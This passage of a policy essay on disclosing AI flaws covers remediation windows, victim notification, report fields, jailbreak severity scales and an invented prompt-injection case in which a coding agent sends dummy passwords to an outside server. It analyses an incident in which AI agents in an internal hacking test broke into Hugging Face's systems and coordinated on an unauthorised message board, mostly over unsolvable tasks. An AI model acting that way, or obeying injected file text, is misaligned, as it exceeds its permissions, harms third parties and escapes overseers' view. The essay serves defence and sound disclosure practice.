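All of this evidence is about bugs in code. The closest evidence for jailbreaks is FAR.AI's finding that it could produce many working ones by combining public techniques, which suggests that others could do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic could use Herr and colleagues' method to measure how often people independently find the same jailbreak, by counting how many participants in their bounties submit it. They could publish that number without revealing any prompt.

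### Models that don't last as long as the window

AI models are replaced so quickly that a finding can stop being useful before the delay ends. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that models stay at the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. If an assessor reports a flaw on the day a model takes the lead and publishes 90 days later, another model will typically have overtaken it about six weeks before publication.

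Agent developers may keep using a model for months after it loses the top place because their product works with it, and they still need to know about its flaws. But customers choosing a supplier pay most attention to the newest models, so they would make many of their choices before a delayed finding came out. The model's developer could then truthfully reply that the report concerns an old model, leaving readers unsure whether the new one has the same weakness.

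Split reports have the same problem, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and the public summary of OpenAI's monitoring gaps both took more than seven weeks to appear. The delay matters less for findings about a company's monitoring or habits, which may last through several models.

A replacement can also end the harm, if the developer withdraws the old model and the new one lacks the flaw. Waiting is then fairly safe, but the public learns about the risk only after it has passed. An assessor can partly avoid this by scheduling publication for the end of the window or the release of a successor, whichever comes first. Before publishing, she should test whether the new model has the same flaw. If it does, publishing the method would put the new model's users at risk, so she might announce only that the flaw remains.

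### Telling the people affected

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

OpenAI didn't know about the incident until August, so most of that delay wasn't caused by an embargo. OpenAI controlled between ten and 40 days of it, depending on when in August it found out. Investigators may have needed some of that time to work out which files the agent had opened. But even with an incomplete warning, the government could have saved its logs before they expired and closed off the route the agent had used.

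The arguments for a remediation window apply to publishing a finding, not to notifying a victim. A private message to the agency that runs the portal lets the agency limit the damage without giving criminals any information, so in the model it lowers *a* without bringing on *b*. The developer doesn't have to repair its agent first, and a dispute with an assessor over severity or redactions is no reason to delay the message.

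An embargo's terms should explicitly allow anyone to warn people already harmed. The duty to warn them will mostly fall on the developer, because an outside assessor who discovers that an agent can be made to leak files usually can't see whose files it has leaked. If she finds a victim, she shouldn't need the developer's consent to tell them.

Notifying victims without making the incident public is harder when there are many of them. A developer that writes to 50,000 people has in effect announced the incident, since some of them will talk to a journalist. It can still leave out the attack method. Victims need to know what happened to their information, when it happened, and what to do about it, and these details are of little use to attackers.

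### Would strict rules cost assessors their access?

A rule that reduces harm from the flaws assessors find could still do damage if it led them to find fewer. Developers might refuse access to anyone who insisted on publishing after 30 days, or stop looking for problems that would then be published. Both effects are plausible, but the support for them is mostly conjecture.

Whether a strict deadline reduces harm depends on how much it speeds up repairs and how many fewer flaws assessors find because of it. In another invented example, there are 100 flaws, and each one that nobody finds does one unit of harm a day, or 365 over a year. Under a lenient rule, developers give generous access and assessors find 80 flaws. Under a strict rule, assessors find fewer, but each flaw they find does only 55 units of harm, as in the case where the deadline speeds up the repair. If developers let repairs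 slip to day 200 under the lenient rule, the strict rule leads to less harm as long as assessors still find at least 43 flaws. If developers finish repairs in 60 days without a deadline, assessors would have to find at least 79 under the strict rule, only one fewer than under the lenient rule.

There is some direct evidence that companies guard this sort of information even when the risk is small. Herr and colleagues asked more than a dozen vendors and open-source projects only for anonymised records of reported flaws. They got none from Apple, Microsoft or Cisco, despite helpful conversations. Google shared its Android records, which one of its employees extracted. Strict publication rules can't explain the refusals, because the study didn't impose any.

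RAND's experience suggests that researchers can gain access by agreeing to secrecy. Ablon and Bogart described their access to the exploits as rare, and they gave the group that supplied them a pseudonym. But outsiders can't examine the data, which Herr and colleagues say makes effective peer review or replication very difficult. This was one supplier's decision, and we don't know whether it would have agreed to other terms.

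The evidence from AI cases is mixed. Four developers took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* without a veto over the public text, which counts against the claim that developers cooperate only when they control publication. But they could redact material and leave silently, so the pilot didn't test a strict rule. The Hugging Face investigation didn't test one either, because OpenAI could redact it.

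Developers may also respond to a strict rule by narrowing access instead of refusing it. OpenAI already bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If OpenAI had to choose between allowing full publication and denying access, it might withhold those models, though nobody outside the company knows whether it would.

People who warn about the effect usually have an interest in the answer. Vendors told Project Zero that some companies might stop trying if it shortened its deadlines. Most of the new deadlines haven't taken effect yet, so it is too early to tell whether the vendors were right. The Hugging Face investigators' worry about deterring developers is good evidence that evaluators fear losing access, but weaker evidence that they would lose it.

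The claim that developers would avoid looking for flaws is even harder to check, because a test that a company decides not to run leaves no record. Fear of liability could also discourage developers from looking, whatever the publication rules are. The prospect of publication could also have the opposite effect, because a company that thinks outsiders will find a flaw and publish it in 30 days would rather find it first.

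A threat to refuse access works only where the assessor needs permission. Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks in a public chatbot, and Project Zero tests products that it can obtain without the vendor's help, so these testers lose little access by setting a strict deadline. Embedded evaluators are in a much weaker position because an AI developer can still decline to let them in. Audit firms, by contrast, can't turn away inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board over its publication rules.

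## What a report can tell agent developers, deployers and defenders

While a developer works on a fix, other people can often reduce the harm if somebody tells them how. If a hospital learns that outsiders can get its email agent to forward private files, and that switching off forwarding prevents this, it can switch forwarding off immediately. A warning that the agent "may be vulnerable to manipulation" would give the hospital little to act on. Neither warning includes the message that fools the agent, so an attacker would still have to work that out.

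### What makes a recommendation actionable

An assessor could write this for the hospital:

> Hospitals that use version 4 of the email agent should switch off forwarding today. Outsiders can get the agent to forward private files, and switching off this setting prevents that. Staff will then have to forward messages by hand. Hospitals can check the change by asking the agent to forward a harmless test message and confirming that it can't.

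These few sentences cover who should act, on which versions and settings, by when, what risk the step reduces, what disruption it causes, and how to check that it worked. Mentioning the disruption makes the advice less attractive, but a manager who learns only afterwards that the change has held up every referral will probably reverse it, whereas one who knew beforehand could have arranged cover. The deadline should reflect the danger. "Today" suits a flaw that attackers are already using, but a hospital that sees it in every warning will soon stop hurrying.

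It isn't always obvious who has to act. On their way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software packages. Its maker, JFrog, released fixes and explained that its cloud customers were already protected, but customers who ran the program on their own servers had to upgrade. Without that explanation, some cloud customers might have looked for an update they didn't need, and some customers with their own servers might have assumed that JFrog had installed the fixes for them.

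The check should also cover the agent's ordinary work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that organisations verify that their fixes don't introduce new problems. A hospital that switches off forwarding should make sure the agent still sorts the mail.

### Agent developers

An agent developer needs a report to describe the conditions under which the agent failed, not just name the model, because the same model can behave very differently in two products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tendency of the company's models to attack infrastructure during a hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI testers often concentrate on models and neglect the systems built around them.

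The conditions of the failure include the model's version, the agent's standing instructions, the tools it could use, the source of the misleading text and the actions it could take without asking. The report should list the agent's permissions separately from what misled it, because those permissions allowed the misled agent to do harm. An agent developer usually can't retrain another company's model, but it can often remove a permission the same day.

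It also needs a regression test, which engineers run after every change to check that an old fault hasn't come back. For the email agent, the test could use a made-up patient file and a mailbox that the engineers control. The agent passes if the file stays where it is. Engineers should run the test many times.

### Deployers

A deployer first wants to know whether it is exposed. Hospital staff, for example, may know a product by the name on the invoice but not know which model it uses. The report should therefore use the product's commercial name, explain where to find the version number, and name the relevant setting as it appears on the screen. It should also list any untested versions, because readers tend to assume that versions it doesn't mention are unaffected.

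An exposed deployer then needs a compensating control.

| Control | What it reduces | What it costs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions, such as access to one folder instead of the whole disk | How much an attacker can reach | Somebody has to work out what the agent needs, and some tasks will fail | Ask the agent to open a harmless file outside the folder |
| Human approval before the agent sends, deletes or buys anything | Harmful actions that a person would recognise | Staff time, and attention that fades with repetition | Request a harmless action and confirm that the agent waits |
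| Switching off the feature | All misuse of that feature | The work the feature did | Ask the agent to use it |

Human approval, which looks like the simplest option, is the easiest to overrate. A nurse who approves sixty requests a day will stop reading them, and a malicious request may look just like the others. An assessor who recommends human approval should describe what a suspicious request looks like. She should also say when deployers can stop requiring approval, or some will keep it for years and others will drop it after a week.

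### Defenders

Defenders need to know what misuse looks like in their records, how far back to search, and whom to contact if they find it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the security company Elastic used the public accounts from July to match each stage of the attack to alerts its customers could switch on. It also collected signs that an AI agent was at work, such as repeating an action that had already succeeded or following a skilful step with a garbled command.

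Elastic sells the product that raises these alerts, so its post is partly an advertisement. But Elastic is careful to recommend signs of an agent only as background for an investigation, not as grounds for automatic blocking. It prefers to watch for outcomes, such as a program collecting passwords or contacting an unfamiliar address. This suits a report that has to keep the attack method secret, because an assessor can tell defenders to look for an agent that sends files to unfamiliar addresses without saying what persuaded it to. The advice also stays useful longer, since an attacker can easily reword a message but still has to get the files out.

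### The fields of a flaw report

The forms that assessors fill in, such as FLARE-AI's, already contain much of this information. Longpre and colleagues found that existing forms had between seven and 53 fields. Assessors wanted short forms, while recipients wanted more detail. FLARE-AI's form has up to 30 fields, depending on the flaw, but requires only six: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the date.

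FLARE-AI's design gives public information to incident databases and full technical detail to developers. A remediation window also requires a decision about dates. One possible division is this:

| When to publish | Fields | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day | Product and version; a general description; what the system should have done; likely harm and who could suffer it; severity; how often the failure occurs; whether it has already caused harm; steps that reduce the risk; plans for further disclosure | Readers can tell whether they are exposed and what to do |
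| After the fix | Exact conditions; technical cause; how the assessor found the flaw; steps to reproduce it, if the method doesn't work on other products | Agent developers can test their own products, and outsiders can check the finding |
| Perhaps never | Working prompts for severe jailbreaks; dangerous answers; session identifiers; personal data in the evidence; the reporter's identity, if she prefers | Publication would help attackers or invade somebody's privacy |

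The private and public versions of a report differ because some details are useful only to the developer. A session identifier, for example, lets the developer find the assessor's conversation in its logs within minutes, but is of no use to anyone else. Other fields need to be split. For example, deployers need the rough conditions ("with forwarding switched on") on the first day, but the exact conditions can wait.

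People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they badly need to know whether the assessor has published the findings or is about to. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question. FLARE-AI includes it too, but the answer in its sample report is a range, "Short-term (1-30 days)", and a developer planning a repair needs the actual date.

### Grading severity

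A severity grade helps readers decide what to deal with first. Software advisories have a standard place for it. JFrog's advisory table lists each flaw's severity, identification number, product, affected versions and dates, with a one-line summary. The summary of a critical flaw in Artifactory reads "Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access". An administrator can see from this how bad an attack could be, but not how to carry one out.

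The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) covers the same flaw. It lists the affected versions and adds that attackers were reportedly already exploiting the flaw. For a defender with ten critical flaws to fix, the reported exploitation may matter more than the severity grade.

Jailbreaks have no settled severity scale. Anthropic has drafted one, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scores on its four criteria add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

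The first criterion is capability gain, or how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. A jailbreak that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Anthropic may raise the resulting level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that no fix is likely soon, so a jailbreak that needs a long remediation window may also get a higher level.

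Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be level 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Since the grade depends on what other tools can do at the time, the assessor should date it and name the tools she compared the model with.

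The measured capability gain could depend on which tools a jailbroken model is compared with. In June Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5, which would put the gain near zero. US officials evidently took the jailbreak more seriously. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. A common scale might have shown which score the two sides disagreed about, though it wouldn't have settled the argument.

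Mozilla's AI bug bounty, 0DIN, uses a different scale. Under its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak's score depends on how many models and companies it affects and how easily someone could adapt it. A jailbreak that works on ten companies' chatbots but yields nothing useful to an attacker could score highly with 0DIN and get a 0 from Anthropic. The difference is defensible because 0DIN's score better indicates how many developers need to hear about the jailbreak, while Anthropic's better indicates how much damage it could do.

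Neither scale helps the hospital much, because its risk depends on how it has configured the agent. A report for deployers could grade the flaw by configuration, for example as critical if the agent can read patient records and minor if it can read only canteen orders. Anthropic's scale also measures what an attacker gains from a jailbroken model, whereas many agent flaws harm the person using the agent.

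### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larch sells Tern, a coding agent that reads a customer's files and writes software. An assessor discovers that text in a file can mislead Tern. On 1 March she writes to Larch and to the developer of the model Tern uses.

> Tern 3.2 sometimes treats text in a project file as an instruction from its user. In our test it then read a file of dummy passwords and sent it to a server we control. This happened in 14 of 50 runs with network access and automatic approval both on. With network access off, Tern still read the passwords but couldn't send them. We attach the test file, session identifiers and complete logs. We have tested only version 3.2 and know of no real attacks. Please confirm by 3 March which versions have the flaw. We plan to publish a general warning on 4 March, without the test file.

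Larch has everything it needs to reproduce the flaw, and it knows what she will publish and when. It confirms that every version since 3.0 has the flaw. On 4 March she publishes an interim notice.

> If you use Tern 3.0, 3.1 or 3.2 with both network access and automatic approval on, a file from an untrusted source can make Tern send your private data to a stranger. Larch is working on a fix. Before you next open files from outside your organisation, switch off network access. This also stops Tern from downloading packages, so if you need downloads, switch off automatic approval instead and read each request. To check either change, ask Tern to fetch your own home page. It should fail or ask first. Search your network records back to 12 January, when version 3.0 came out, for connections from Tern to addresses you don't recognise. If you find any, replace every password Tern could read and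 contact Larch's security team. We will post an update by 18 March.

The notice adds instructions for people the private report wasn't meant for. It leaves out the test file, its wording, the file type and the logs. Larch releases a fix on 29 March, and the assessor publishes again after she retests it.

> Install Tern 3.3 by 5 April. It asks before sending data to any address you haven't approved, even with automatic approval on. Versions 3.0 to 3.2 are still unsafe with the settings we described. In 300 runs using our original file and 40 new variants, Tern 3.3 sent no data without asking. In nine of those runs it still tried to follow the text in the file, so keep passwords out of folders it can read. After updating, you can switch network access back on.

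Customers learn that the repair blocks the harmful action but doesn't stop files from misleading Tern. The notice still doesn't explain how to write such a file. The technical account follows on 10 May, mainly for people who build other agents.

> Tern passed the user's request and the contents of files to the model together, and the model couldn't reliably distinguish them. Automatic approval then let it send data without anyone seeing the request to do so. You can test your own agent by putting a harmless instruction in a file, asking the agent to summarise the file, and counting how often it obeys the instruction instead. The test should use dummy data and a server you control. Our results for each setting are below. We are withholding our wording because it also works on two other agents whose makers haven't finished fixing them. Agent developers can ask us for the test file.

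This explains the cause and lets others look for the same weakness. The assessor gives the file only to agent developers she has checked, because anyone who had it could replace the harmless instruction with a harmful one. Once there are fixes for the other two agents, she can reconsider this limit.

### How useful was OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach?

Hugging Face's first notice was fairly similar to the interim notice in the invented case. In *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company said that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems through a malicious dataset. It advised users to replace their access tokens (the digital keys to their accounts) and review recent activity, and gave an address for reports. It had closed the flaw by then, but was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data and didn't yet know whose agent it was.

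OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July and published its full technical report on 26 August, partly to help the rest of the industry. Some of the report's lessons are specific enough for other AI companies to use.

The best example concerns impossible tasks. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can break into software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board during the incident. Another company can look for tasks in its own tests that no model has solved, remove the broken ones, and reward agents for stopping when they are stuck. It can then measure whether its agents make fewer attempts to break the rules.

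OpenAI's technical report also describes how the company missed its chances to intervene, which is the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to the report, an alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, but the people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. Another team had noticed similar behaviour in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a further incident on 5 July.

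Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Any company that tests agents could adopt this rule next week. It would cause some unnecessary pauses. The company could test it by staging an alert at three in the morning.

OpenAI also recommends monitoring internal tests as closely as released products. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors with the incident in mind. The advice is still sound, since the monitors it already had weren't running on these tests.

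Other passages are too vague to copy. OpenAI's plan for training includes "Improving reward model coverage, sensitivity, and consistency", but another developer could read that and still not know what to change. The hundredfold improvement from ChatGPT's instructions and software would be more useful as before-and-after rates, because a fall from 50% to 0.5% leaves much more risk than a fall from 1% to 0.01%.

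The advice to organisations outside the AI industry is weaker still. OpenAI tells them to expect coordinated AI attackers and to rely on several independent defences, limited permissions and strong authentication. This is sensible, but security teams have heard most of it for years, and it wouldn't help a hospital decide what to do first. OpenAI also wants organisations to attack their own systems continuously with their own AI agents. That is more specific, but few hospitals have the staff for it.

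Defenders learned more from the victim, Hugging Face. Its investigators first sent the attack records to leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then switched to a model they could run on their own servers. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, drew on this experience to advise testing such a model before an incident. A security team can test the model by giving it the records of an old attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise finds the most useful lessons in containment and forensics rather than in anything specific to advanced AI.

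OpenAI's own mistakes were in running tests, so it would be unfair to expect it to write mainly for hospitals. But the lessons about impossible tasks and the 30-minute rule wouldn't have helped an attacker, so OpenAI had no security reason to hold them back until the full report. It did share some updates earlier, on its blog and at a security conference.

### Too much detail or too little

Even a general warning can help attackers find the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build a working exploit from a public report, or just by studying a patch. Someone who reads the first notice about Tern learns which product to attack and roughly how, and a language model could help them work out the details.

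Whether the notice still reduces harm depends on how many people act on it. Suppose it multiplies attacks on unprotected users by *k*, and a share *s* of users protect themselves completely. The notice then multiplies total harm by *k* × (1 − *s*). If it doubles the attacks, it reduces harm only if more than half of users act. If it raises them by a quarter, more than a fifth must act. The case for publishing early is therefore much better when an assessor can write a warning that most users will understand and follow. With a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, *s* is close to zero, so the pressure on the developer has to justify an early announcement.

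The total can also fall while some people end up worse off. A small clinic with no technical staff may never see the notice, and it will face twice as many attacks. If Larch can change the setting for its customers remotely, it should do so before the notice comes out. If it can't, it can at least email them.

The opposite objection is that nobody can check or use a report without the details. An assessor who writes "we found a serious flaw but can't say more" might be exaggerating, and the company can easily dismiss her. Early accounts can also mislead readers. In its first notice, Hugging Face wrote that the intruder's model might be a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. The agents were in fact running on OpenAI's own models in an internal test with reduced safeguards.

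Readers can still check a lot without the method. The interim notice about Tern lists the versions and settings, and a customer can confirm the advice in a minute by asking Tern to fetch a web page. The assessor could add the number of runs and failures, and name an independent expert who has seen the full report and agrees with it. She could also publish a digital fingerprint of that report, which is a short code computed from its text. Readers can't learn anything useful about a long document from the code, but when she releases the full version, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that she hasn't changed the text.
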